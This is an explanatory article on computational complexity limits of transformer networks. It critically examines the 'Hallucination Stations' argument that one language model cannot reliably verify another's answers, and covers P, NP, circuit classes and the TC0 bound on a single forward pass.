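# Complexity limits on what neural networks can check

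## Networks, checking tasks and the vocabulary of complexity

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Researchers have applied it to the neural networks behind language models, and some of their results bear on whether one AI system can reliably check the work of another. For example, a delivery company might have one AI agent plan a route through forty stops, or write the program that plans such routes, and the dispatcher might ask a second agent whether the result is right. The second agent is a neural network of a fixed size, and some authors conclude from this alone that there are answers it can never reliably check. Whether that follows depends on how such a network computes and on what "right" means for a route or a program.

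### One forward pass

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to one output. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe the steps in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input layer then turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding a vector that depends on the token to one that depends on its position in the text. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

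The attention step moves information between positions. The layer computes three vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, the key and the value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. In a model that generates text, position i draws only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward step then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, and applies a second matrix and constant vector. The layer adds the result of each step to that step's input. After the last layer, the network computes its output from one vector, normally the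 one at the final position. The output is either a probability, which the network rounds to accept or reject, or the next token.

Within a layer, all positions can go through these steps at the same time. The layers must run one after another, and their number does not change when the text gets longer.

Training sets the weights, the numbers in those matrices, and they stay the same while the model is in use. The designers also fix the number of layers, the length of the vectors, the precision of each number (commonly 16 or 32 bits) and the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take in. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as a typical window. The length of the input varies within that window, and the number of tokens the model generates also varies. Each new token takes another forward pass over the text so far, so a model that first writes out intermediate reasoning,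 known as a chain of thought, does more computation than one that answers at once.

Theorists idealise this picture by dropping the context window, so that the input can be any length. Many also let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length, because a network with a fixed number of bits cannot average evenly over a very long text without the weight on each position rounding to zero. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason, citing earlier work.

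### What "right" can mean

A checking task is a yes-or-no problem about a question x and a proposed answer y. The task defines which pairs (x, y) are right, and the checker accepts or rejects each pair it is given. The checker can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one.

The dispatcher's request could mean several things. She may want to know whether the route meets a condition, such as visiting all forty stops and staying under 300 kilometres. A checker can tick off the stops and add up the legs. She may instead want to know whether the route is the best possible, which is also a claim about every other route, and forty stops can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways. For the program, she probably wants to know that it has no fault, meaning that no input makes it crash or skip a stop. This is also a claim about a huge number of cases, and a thousand successful test runs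 show only that the program meets a condition on a thousand inputs. Finally, she may want to know whether a claim about the world is true, such as that the bridge on the twelfth leg is open today. Calculations on the route and the map can't settle that, so someone has to look at the bridge or trust a report from someone who did.

Complexity theory applies directly only where "right" has a formal definition. In practice, this means the conditions, the optimality claims and the absence of faults, and only after someone has written down exactly what counts. What they write down can itself be wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof, found by an internal Claude model, of Valiant's conjecture, a problem about algebraic computation open since 1979. The company also published a version in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. But as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough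 In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out, a successful Lean check establishes the statement encoded in the files, not that this statement captures what the paper claims. Likewise, a delivery program can satisfy its specification exactly and still be wrong because the specification omits one-way streets.

### Big-O, P, NP and coNP

Big-O notation describes how the number of steps a procedure takes grows with the input size n. A procedure takes O(n²) steps if, for all inputs beyond some size, the number of steps is at most a constant times n². For example, checking a list of n items for duplicates by comparing every pair takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, which is O(n²), so doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the work. The notation leaves out the constant and the size from which the bound holds. Results in this form are asymptotic, meaning they describe behavior as inputs grow without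 limit.

Complexity theory studies how the resources a problem requires grow with input length, rather than fixing one length, because if inputs have a maximum length there are only finitely many of them, and a large enough table could hold all the answers. Strobl and colleagues note that many of the distinctions between classes of problems then disappear.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves on every input of size n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Deciding whether a road map has a route of at most ten kilometres between two given junctions is in P. This is a worst-case standard because the bound must hold on every input. A problem can therefore fall outside P because of rare, contrived inputs and still be easy on nearly all inputs that arise in practice.

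NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) gives the example of the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a set of points joined by edges has a path that visits each point exactly once. The best known algorithms take exponential time to decide this, but anyone can check a proposed path by following it. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers suspect that P does not equal NP, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has an accepted proof.

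A problem is in coNP when every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short proof that can be checked. One example is deciding whether a map has no path that visits each junction exactly once. A single such path proves that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a form of short evidence that would always confirm a "yes".

These classes suggest that some of the dispatcher's requests are easier to check than one might expect. If a condition is of the kind that defines an NP problem, checking that an answer meets it is in P, more or less by definition. The conjecture that P differs from NP is therefore no reason to think such checking is hard. If anything, it implies that for some problems checking an answer is easier than finding one. Claims that an answer is optimal or that a program has no faults can be harder to check. The claim that a tour of forty stops is the shortest is in coNP,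 because a shorter tour would refute it. If a program always stops within a polynomial number of steps, the claim that it has no fault on inputs of limited length is also in coNP, because one bad input of that length would refute it. With no limit on running time, the claim can be much harder to check. Optimality is not always hard to check, however. For a route between two points with no stops on the way, a fast algorithm finds the shortest distance, and the checker can compare the route's length with it.

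The hardest problems in a class are called complete. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation. Satisfiability, or SAT, is complete for NP. It is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. Deciding whether a formula is true under every setting of its variables is complete for coNP.

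### Circuits and the ladder of classes

Circuits describe a single forward pass better than P and NP, which are too coarse for a computation that does a great deal at once but in only a few successive stages. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes a simple function of its input bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit for "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" has a NOT gate that feeds an OR gate, so its size and depth are both two. A threshold gate's output depends on whether the number of its inputs that are 1 passes a fixed limit. In an example from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), a gate that outputs 1 if at most three of its inputs are 1 outputs 0 on 110011, which has four 1s.

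One circuit handles inputs of one length only, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one per length. Without further restriction such a family can cheat, since the circuit for length n may have the answer for that length built in, even to a question that no algorithm can decide. Theorists therefore usually require uniformity: a single algorithm with very modest resources must produce every circuit in the family. Under that requirement the classes line up, each contained in the next:

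AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊆ NP

| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Is at least one of n bits a 1? |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that count and compare | Are more than half of n bits 1? |
| NC1 | Polynomial size and depth O(log n), with at most two inputs per gate | After n given reshufflings of five cups, is every cup back in its place? |
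| L | An algorithm with O(log n) bits of working memory | On a map of two-way streets, can one get from A to B? |
| P | An algorithm that takes polynomial time | Do given facts and if-then rules force a given conclusion? |
| NP | A polynomial-time check of supplied evidence | Is there a path that visits every junction exactly once? |

The examples for NC1, L, P and NP are complete for their classes. The class coNP stands beside NP, and it also contains P.

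Mathematicians have proved only one of these five steps to be strict. AC0 is smaller than TC0, because constant-depth circuits of polynomial size without counting gates cannot compute majority. Researchers strongly believe that the other four steps are strict too, but have not proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on the separation of constant-depth from logarithmic-depth circuits, which it describes as widely believed and a fundamental open problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 = P remains possible. A few unconditional results exist for classes that are further apart. Strobl and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is the same sum as the determinant but without the minus signs.

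Many limits on networks are therefore conditional theorems, which hold if some conjecture does, so it is useful to keep track of which conjecture each one assumes. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, takes exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that hundreds of papers start from this hypothesis, and that the proof had passed a Lean check but had not been reviewed externally. The claimed algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it would not disprove P ≠ NP. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains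 that Valiant's conjecture does not imply P ≠ NP, though the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

It is hard to judge from circuit research how far off a proof separating P from NP is. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes another unreviewed proof, which shows that general circuits need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a, to detect a duplicate in a list. Earlier lower bounds for comparable problems were only linear in n. Using circuits to separate P from NP would require proving that some problem in NP needs more than polynomially many gates.

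### Existence, training and accuracy

A proof of where a checking task sits on the ladder of complexity classes bears most directly on expressivity, which is whether any setting of a network's weights computes the function. Whether training finds such a setting and whether the trained model is accurate on the inputs it receives are separate questions. If no setting works, training cannot find one, but the model may still do well in use if its failures fall on inputs that rarely come up. If a setting does exist, the other two questions remain open.

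Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran experiments in which the three differed, reported in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained small transformers from scratch on inputs of up to 256 items. In separate runs, they trained on inputs of at most 32 items and tested on inputs of up to 256. They also gave most of the tasks to five pretrained language models, with intermediate reasoning switched off and inputs of up to 128 items. A task counted as solved at 90% accuracy, corrected for guessing where applicable.

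Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Strobl and colleagues list a 2022 construction showing that suitable weights exist, but the small transformers did not fit even their training examples. A likely reason is that flipping any one bit flips the answer. Earlier theoretical work links such sensitivity to solutions that are isolated in the space of weights and so hard for training to reach. The small transformers succeeded on majority, including on inputs eight times longer than any in training, while none of the pretrained models reached the threshold at 128 items. On the problem of deciding whether a graph contains a given edge, the small transformers failed and at least one pretrained model succeeded.

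Across all the tasks, predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy. Altabaa and colleagues add that a correct prediction of failure can rest on the wrong explanation. Several of the theories they tested class parity as hard because no choice of weights would let the theory's idealised network compute it. But the trained networks failed to fit the training data, which suggests that the obstacle was in the training.

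## The argument from counting operations

One widely reported argument that language models cannot check certain answers rests on a count of arithmetic operations and does not depend on how the models are trained. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, note that a transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of a given length. They reason that the model cannot do a task that needs more arithmetic than that, and that a second model of the same kind cannot check the result. They call the resulting wrong answers hallucinations, the usual word for fluent output that is false or nonsensical.

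Most of the steps between the count and the conclusion fail, although a weaker conclusion is correct.

### Publication and reception

Varin Sikka is at Stanford University. His father, Vishal Sikka, is at Vianai Systems and was once chief technology officer of the software company SAP. They posted the six-page paper as a preprint on 10 July 2025 and revised it twice in the next five days. In a note on the record, they said they planned to submit it to AAAI-26, a large AI conference, "after reviews".

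Few people noticed the paper until Wired featured it in January 2026. Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* quotes Vishal Sikka, who told Wired of AI agents, "There is no way they can be reliable." He also agreed with the interviewer that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants. Futurism adds that the complexity at which models fail is "pretty low". In Romania, HotNews.ro's *Un nou studiu susține că inteligența artificială dezvoltată în prezent* repeats a Gizmodo article's claim that the paper gives sceptics of language models a solid mathematical foundation for their doubts. *The ceiling problem*, an opinion piece in Financial Express, describes a ceiling that engineering can raise but never remove, and compares a model that checks its own work to a ruler that calibrates itself.

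Sources conflict on whether the paper has passed peer review. Futurism says it has not, and HotNews.ro calls it a preprint, but Paper Notes' *Hallucination Detection*, a page of paper summaries, lists it under AAAI 2026. That label is weak evidence that the main conference accepted it, because the same page also lists a paper on scoring the reliability of open-source models that appears among the *accepted papers* of an AAAI-26 workshop. Sikka and Sikka's paper is not on that workshop's list, though another workshop may have accepted it. Without an entry in the conference proceedings, "preprint" is the safest description.

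### What one pass costs

Sikka and Sikka put the number of operations needed to run a transformer at O(N²d), where N is the number of tokens in the input and d is the length of the vector at each position. Attention compares every position with every other, which gives the N², and each comparison uses dot products that take about d multiplications in total, which gives the d. They also give a fuller formula, O(N²d + Nd²), but drop the second term, reasoning that inputs are usually much longer than the vectors. Some models accept a million tokens or more.

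They also report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, measured on their system, performs 109,243,372,873 floating-point operations on any 17-token input, regardless of its content. Their 17-token inputs include a request to explain renewable energy and a small algebra puzzle.

This measurement does not fit the formula. Llama 3.2 3B has vectors of 3,072 entries, so N²d for 17 tokens is 17² × 3,072 = 887,808. The measured count is about 123,000 times larger. Big-O notation allows for a constant factor, but a factor that large suggests that most of the operations come from steps that N²d does not count.

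Most of a language model's computation is multiplication by its weights. According to course material from the University of Illinois (2026), the main work is roughly one multiplication per parameter for each word the model produces. Each multiplication comes with an addition, and the same cost applies to each token the model reads. Llama 3.2 3B has about 3.21 billion parameters, so processing 17 tokens takes about 2 × 3.21 billion × 17 operations, or about 109 billion.

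| For one pass over 17 tokens | Operations |
|---|---|
| N²d | 887,808 |
| All attention scores and weighted averages, over 28 layers | about 99 million |
| One multiplication and one addition per parameter per token | about 109.1 billion |
| Count reported by Sikka and Sikka | 109.2 billion |

The third line matches the measurement to within about 0.1%. It corresponds to the Nd² term that Sikka and Sikka dropped, since the number of entries in each layer's weight matrices is proportional to d². The largest of these matrices are in the feed-forward step. The teaching page *tensor shapes* puts that step at about 65% of all operations in a typical layer, and notes that only the attention scores and weighted averages grow with the square of the length.

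The N² term does dominate for very long inputs. In Llama 3.2 3B, the two operation counts are equal at roughly 19,000 tokens, or about twice that if the software skips the pairs in which a position would attend to a later one. The formula therefore reasonably describes growth when d stays fixed and N increases without limit, but it is far too low as an estimate of what a real model does with an ordinary prompt. Correcting it raises the supposed ceiling but does not remove it, because the number of operations in one pass still depends only on the model and the length of the input.

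### Three example tasks

The first example is to list every string of length k that can be made from n different tokens. There are nᵏ such strings, so any system that writes them all out needs at least nᵏ steps. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model limited to O(N²d) operations cannot do this. They extend the conclusion to any variant of the task, including the question of how many strings there are.

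That extension is a mistake, because a question about an enormous set can have an answer that is easy to compute. The answer to "how many?" is nᵏ, which can be computed without listing the strings. For two tokens and length 20, it is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which can be found by doubling 2 nineteen times. A checker can confirm the claim "there are 1,048,576 such strings" in the same way.

Listing the strings does take an exponential number of steps, but the limit that stops a model is the length of its output. The model generates each token of the list in a separate forward pass, so its total work grows with the list. The work per token is small, since moving from one string to the next is like adding 1 to a binary number. At one token per symbol and one per separator, a list of all strings of length 14 over a two-symbol alphabet would just fit in a context window of 256,000 tokens, while the list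 for length 15 would need over 520,000.

Their second example is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices computes each of the n² entries of the product from n multiplications, so it takes n³ multiplications in all. Sikka and Sikka treat this cubic growth as more than O(N²d) allows, but they are comparing powers of two different quantities. The size of the matrices is n, and the length of the prompt is N. If each entry takes at least one token, the two matrices fill at least 2n² tokens:

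N ≥ 2n², so n³ ≤ (N/2)^1.5

Multiplying two matrices by the schoolbook method takes fewer than N² multiplications, where N is the number of input tokens, even before N² is multiplied by d. For example, two 100-by-100 matrices take up at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method needs one million multiplications. The same is true for matrices of other shapes. For an m-by-n matrix and an n-by-p matrix, the input has at least mn + np tokens, and the mnp multiplications never exceed N²/4.

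Sikka and Sikka say the failure occurs when the matrices' dimensions exceed the number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary. Their formula for the number of operations doesn't include vocabulary size. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and a square matrix with that many rows has over 16 billion entries. No current model could read a matrix that large, so whether it had enough operations to multiply it would never matter. This doesn't show that language models multiply matrices accurately, only that counting operations gives no reason why they couldn't.

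The same confusion affects another item on their list of cubic tasks, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distances between all pairs of n points in a road network. If the prompt gives a distance for every pair, its length grows with n², and the matrix calculation applies again. If each junction has only a few roads, the prompt can be much shorter, but the checker can then use a different algorithm that searches outward from each junction in turn and takes only slightly more than n² steps, compared with n³ for Floyd–Warshall.

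The third example concerns AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out tasks such as booking travel or writing software. One agent proposes a round trip through a set of cities, and another must verify that no round trip is shorter. Sikka and Sikka state that, without precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations, the second agent must compare the proposal with all (n−1)!/2 possible routes. They estimate about 10¹⁷ routes for 20 cities, though the exact number is 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶.

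Held and Karp's 1962 method needs far fewer steps, yet it uses no precomputed bounds and always finds the true minimum. It starts from a fixed city. For every set S of other cities, and every city j in S, it records the length of the shortest path that leaves the start, visits every city in S once and ends at j. To find this length, it considers each city i that could come just before j. It takes the recorded length of the shortest path that covers the rest of S and ends at i, adds the distance from i to j, and keeps the smallest total. It does this for all sets of one city, then two, and so on up to the full set, and finally adds the distance back to the start. The method saves steps because it keeps only the shortest path to i through a given set of cities, so it never has to extend the longer paths that visit the same cities in a different order.

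The number of steps is about n² × 2ⁿ. For 20 cities, that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, roughly 145 million times fewer than there are routes.

| Cities on the round trip | Possible routes | Held–Karp steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 40 | 1 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 4 × 10²¹ |

The Held–Karp operation count still grows exponentially, so the same difficulty arises for longer routes. It is plausible but unproven that every exact method needs exponentially many operations. If P equals NP, some method can verify shortest tours in polynomial time.

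At 20 cities, the task isn't clearly above Sikka and Sikka's own threshold of N²d. The prompt must list 190 distances, which take 380 tokens at two tokens each. For Llama 3.2 3B, N²d is then about 4.4 × 10⁸, almost the same as the Held–Karp count. A pass over those tokens actually takes over two trillion operations.

Counting operations can only rule tasks out, so having enough operations for Held–Karp does not show that the model can run it in one pass. The operations in a pass follow a fixed pattern. Most of them multiply a number by a stored weight, and the 28 layers run one after another. For the model to run Held–Karp, some setting of the weights would have to make this pattern carry out the right additions and comparisons in the right order, and training would have to find that setting. Computing the parity of a 256-bit string takes only 255 additions, yet the small transformers that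 Altabaa and colleagues trained failed at it with far more operations available.

### The time hierarchy theorem

Sikka and Sikka generalize from these examples in their Theorem 1. They claim that if a prompt of length N contains a computational task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N, then a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". The two-sentence proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965.

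The time hierarchy theorem shows that a computer can solve more problems when given more time. In its usual modern form, it applies to two time limits, f(n) and g(n), when g is easy to compute and grows faster than f by more than a logarithmic factor. There is then a yes-or-no problem that some program can solve within a constant times g(n) steps but no program can solve within a constant times f(n) steps. For example, f(n) = n² and g(n) = n³ meet these conditions.

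The proof constructs such a problem. The input is the text of a program, with some padding to make it longer. To answer, one runs that program on its own text for about g(n) steps. If the program finishes and answers "yes", the right answer is "no". Otherwise it is "yes". Suppose some program q solved this problem within the smaller limit f(n). Given its own text with enough padding, q would finish within the g(n) steps, and the right answer would be the opposite of whatever q answered. So q would be wrong on that input, which means no such program exists.

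The problem in this proof is constructed only to defeat faster programs, so the theorem does not show that any particular everyday task needs n³ steps. The standard method for multiplying matrices takes about n³ steps, for example, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81, and later methods have lower exponents. To apply the hierarchy theorem to a practical task, one would first have to prove that every possible algorithm for it is slow, and for most practical tasks nobody has such a proof. Financial Express also skips this step, writing that no cleverness lets anyone solve a thousand-piece jigsaw in the time that a ten-piece one takes. That is true of jigsaws because someone has to place each piece, but the minimum amount of work in a computational task has to be proved.

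The wording of Theorem 1 is also a problem, because "complexity O(n³)" is an upper bound. A task that takes n steps also has complexity O(n³), so read literally, the theorem covers adding up a column of figures. Sikka and Sikka evidently mean a task that needs at least n³ steps, but even then the theorem doesn't follow from their cost formula. Since n is less than N, n³ is less than N³, which is no more than N²d when the prompt has at most d tokens. For Llama 3.2 3B, d is 3,072, so a task that needs n³ steps is below the threshold for every prompt of up to 3,072 tokens.

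The word "unavoidably" is also too strong. The hierarchy theorem implies that a program within the smaller time limit gets some inputs wrong, but it may be right on most of them, including all those that come up in practice. Sikka and Sikka partly accept this, writing that a model may "accidentally be correct" although it carried out the task incorrectly, but they count such answers as hallucinations too. Under that definition, a checker that accepts a correct route and rejects a wrong one has still hallucinated if it took fewer steps than the task is supposed to require. The theorem does not establish how often a checker's verdicts are wrong, which is what someone who relies on it mainly wants to know.

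A model can also decline to answer. Futurism reports that researchers at OpenAI reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a language model "can abstain when uncertain", but adds that popular chatbots rarely do so. Abstaining takes very little computation. A checker that accepts an answer only after completing a valid check, and otherwise reports that it could not verify the answer, never accepts a wrong one, though it fails to confirm some right ones. According to Financial Express, the Sikkas also claim that a model over its limit cannot recognise that it has failed. Their proof counts operations and does not address whether a model can recognise its own limits.

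### Checking another agent's answer

Sikka and Sikka derive the corollary that language models cannot correctly verify the results of some tasks. This is true given a fixed limit on the model's total work. But they make a stronger claim when discussing agents. Suppose agent A₁ solves a problem that takes at least n³ steps, and agent A₂ must verify the solution. They argue that A₂ will in general fail, because any verification procedure would also need at least n³ steps.

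They give no proof of that last step, and matrix multiplication is a counterexample. A randomised test can check a claimed product in about n² steps, with only a small chance of missing an error. More generally, verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding it, as Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation*.

Sikka and Sikka also state that verification is often harder than the task itself, but their example, the travelling salesperson problem, does not support this. An agent that can find the shortest tour can also check a proposed one by finding the shortest tour itself and comparing the two lengths. Checking optimality therefore takes at most a little more computation than solving the problem, and it may take much less with helpful evidence.

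Sikka and Sikka are right about some tasks, and verifying software is probably the most important. An agent may write a correct program in a few minutes without establishing that it is correct. To verify it, a checker may have to consider every state the program can reach. Sikka and Sikka cite model checking, in which software searches all the states of a system for one that breaks a rule. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Thirty on/off switches, for example, have 2³⁰ combined settings, or about a billion. Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical for people and conventional software as well as for neural networks, so engineers look for proofs that cover many states at once.

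Their other examples are vehicle routing, packing goods into bins, and scheduling crews. As with the delivery route, solutions to these problems are hard to check mainly when they are claimed to be the best possible. A company that wants a workable crew schedule at a reasonable price may never need to show that no better one exists.

### One token and a whole answer

A more basic problem with the argument is that it treats a limit on one token as a limit on the whole answer. The formula O(N²d) describes the number of operations in one forward pass, which produces one token. Sikka and Sikka describe this correctly in their first example, where a separate O(N²d) calculation produces each token of the answer. But when they turn to agents, they write that all of A₂'s operations are limited to O(N²d).

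After Llama 3.2 3B has read a 17-token prompt, each further token takes at least 6.4 billion more operations, even when the software caches earlier results. An answer of a thousand tokens takes more than six trillion operations, nearly 60 times as many as the prompt. An agent may generate many more tokens, since it can read the results of its actions, revise its work and start again. If the number of generated tokens can increase with the size of the task, the total number of operations can grow faster than N², and the comparison with a cubic task no longer works.

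The per-pass limit applies directly to a checker that must respond at once with a single "accept" or "reject". Many automated graders work this way, but the people who set them up could choose otherwise.

Sikka and Sikka anticipate this objection. They ask whether reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, can use the additional tokens to supply the missing computation. They say that "intuitively" they don't believe so and give two reasons, but they leave a rigorous analysis for later work.

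The first objection is that the basic operation of a reasoning model has the same limited complexity as before, and that a single step may need more than this. Any computer has the same limitation. A processor does a tiny amount of work in each cycle, but it can multiply large matrices by using many cycles. Any task that an ordinary program can perform breaks down into small steps. Held–Karp, for instance, consists entirely of additions and comparisons. Theorists have proved, for idealised transformers, that a polynomial number of reasoning steps is enough to solve every problem in P. The objection applies only if a model faces a step that is too hard for one pass and has no way to divide it.

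Their second reason is better. Many complex tasks would require far more tokens than a model has available for reasoning. If a model wrote out the Held–Karp calculation for 20 cities at just one token per step, it would need about 400 million tokens, some 1,600 times a window of 256,000. The token limit is a real bottleneck here, even though a laptop can do the same calculation easily. They also cite experiments by Apple researchers in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But whether a model runs out of tokens depends on the model, the task and how compactly the model can write its reasoning. This has to be worked out case by case and does not follow from the cubic threshold in Theorem 1.

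### What a fixed budget rules out

A more careful version of the argument counts operations across the whole system, including every pass and every tool it uses. Let B be the largest number of operations the system can perform before it must answer. If every correct method for a task needs more than B operations on at least one input, then the system will give a wrong answer or no answer on some input. This holds for neural networks, conventional software and anything else that computes.

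For a language model without tools, B is easy to estimate. Llama 3.2 3B performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ operations if it fills its window of about 128,000 tokens once. However well it was trained, it could not compare all 6 × 10¹⁶ routes through 20 cities within that total. This rules out comparing all the routes, but ruling out the task itself requires a lower bound that covers every method, including undiscovered ones and, for inputs of limited length, tables of stored answers.

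Such bounds do exist for some tasks. Sikka and Sikka give the simplest example, which is that writing a list of 2ᵏ strings takes at least 2ᵏ steps by any method. They also mention the reachability problem for vector addition systems. The problem is to decide whether a set of counters can get from one setting to another using only permitted changes, without any counter dropping below zero. Researchers proved in 2021 that the worst-case time for this problem grows like the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponents of fixed height. A system whose work grows only polynomially therefore cannot solve every instance, so it cannot check every proposed answer by solving the problem again.

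Sikka and Sikka offer another construction that they consider sufficient on its own. Someone counts the operations a particular model performs on a prompt of a given length, then writes a prompt telling the model to carry out a task that takes more operations. The model clearly can't do this within the operations it performs. But an instruction to use a certain number of operations has no answer for a checker to get right or wrong. A checking task would need a question whose answer can't be found in fewer operations, and showing that again requires a lower bound.

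Sikka and Sikka considerably narrow their conclusion in their discussion. They write that their work is about individual language models, and concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". They cite Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, who described intelligence as something that can emerge from simpler parts. Vishal Sikka similarly told Wired, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that a "pure LLM" has the limitation but that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

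This is hard to reconcile with Theorem 1, which explicitly includes agents built on language models. Two agents may well run on the same weights, in which case they are one network run more times. If their combined work can exceed the limit for a single pass, so can the work of one model that generates a long answer. Tools make a bigger difference. An agent that has to verify a 20-city tour can write a short Held–Karp program and run it on an ordinary processor, which finishes the 400 million steps in seconds. The model has to write a correct program and read its output correctly, but the number of operations in its forward pass no longer limits the size of the check.

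## What one forward pass cannot compute

A billion additions have the same operation count whether they can run in parallel or must run one after another. In a transformer, most operations run in parallel and only the layers must run in sequence, so theorists who study single passes have concentrated on circuit depth.

The central result on these limits is a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal. It covers transformers with a fixed number of layers whose numbers have O(log n) bits when the input has n tokens. Threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can reproduce the forward pass of any such transformer, so one pass can solve only problems in TC0, whatever the weights.

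### How a layer becomes a circuit

The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit, and most parts become lookup tables. Suppose a step's result depends on only 20 bits. Those bits have 2²⁰ possible settings, about a million, so the circuit can have one AND gate for each setting, which outputs 1 exactly when the input matches that setting. For each output bit, an OR gate then combines the AND gates for the settings at which that bit should be 1. Counting the NOT gates at the start, the circuit has depth three, whatever function it computes. In general, a step that depends on c log₂ n bits, for a constant c, has nᶜ possible settings, so its table grows only polynomially with n.

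In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, everything the network stores at one position fits into O(log n) bits. The attention score of one position for another depends on the bits stored at those two positions, so a lookup table can supply it. Tables can also compute each multiplication and division, as well as the whole feed-forward step, since that step works on one position at a time.

Adding up values from all n positions with a table would take more than 2ⁿ gates, because the sum depends on more than n bits. The circuit therefore needs gates that count. To find how many of n bits are 1, it uses n threshold gates in parallel, where gate k outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1. The count is k when gate k outputs 1 and gate k+1 outputs 0, and a few more gates convert k to binary. To add n long numbers, the circuit counts the 1s in every column at once. Each count has only about log n digits,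 so about log n numbers remain to be added, which takes a constant number of further stages. For floating-point numbers, the circuit first shifts each one to make it an integer, then adds exactly and rounds the total.

Comparing two numbers is easier. The circuit tests all binary digit positions in parallel, checking at each whether the first number has a 1, the second has a 0, and all higher digits agree. The first number is larger if any of these tests succeeds. This takes constant depth and requires no gates that count their inputs.

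One layer then has the following depth, where s is the constant depth of the adding circuit:

| Step in one layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Compute the scores for all pairs of positions | 3 |
| Add up the scores for each position | s |
| Turn the scores into weights and multiply them by the values | 3 |
| Add up the weighted values | s |
| Carry out the feed-forward step | 3 |

Each layer adds 9 + 2s to the circuit's depth, and the input layer adds 3. A network with 28 layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + 28 × (9 + 2s) = 255 + 56s. A prompt of a million tokens needs a far larger circuit than a prompt of 17 tokens, but the depth is the same. A network with a fixed number of layers is therefore in TC0.

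The argument so far shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one program with O(log n) bits of memory can print the circuit for any length, which makes the family uniform and therefore comparable with classes such as L and P. The circuit is repetitive, so the program only has to store which layer, position and table entry it has reached. It fills in each table by running the network's arithmetic on every possible setting, one at a time.

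### Assumptions and a stronger version

The theorem allows any rule for computing attention scores, as long as the computation fits into O(log n) bits of memory. It requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the input grows. It covers only a single output, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output back, as in a chain of thought.

Letting precision grow with log n is a generous assumption, since real models use a fixed number of bits. With fixed precision, transformers recognise only problems in the smaller class AC0, according to the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta. The survey also describes the TC0 bound as essentially tight, because transformers with O(log n) bits can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with the length of the input.

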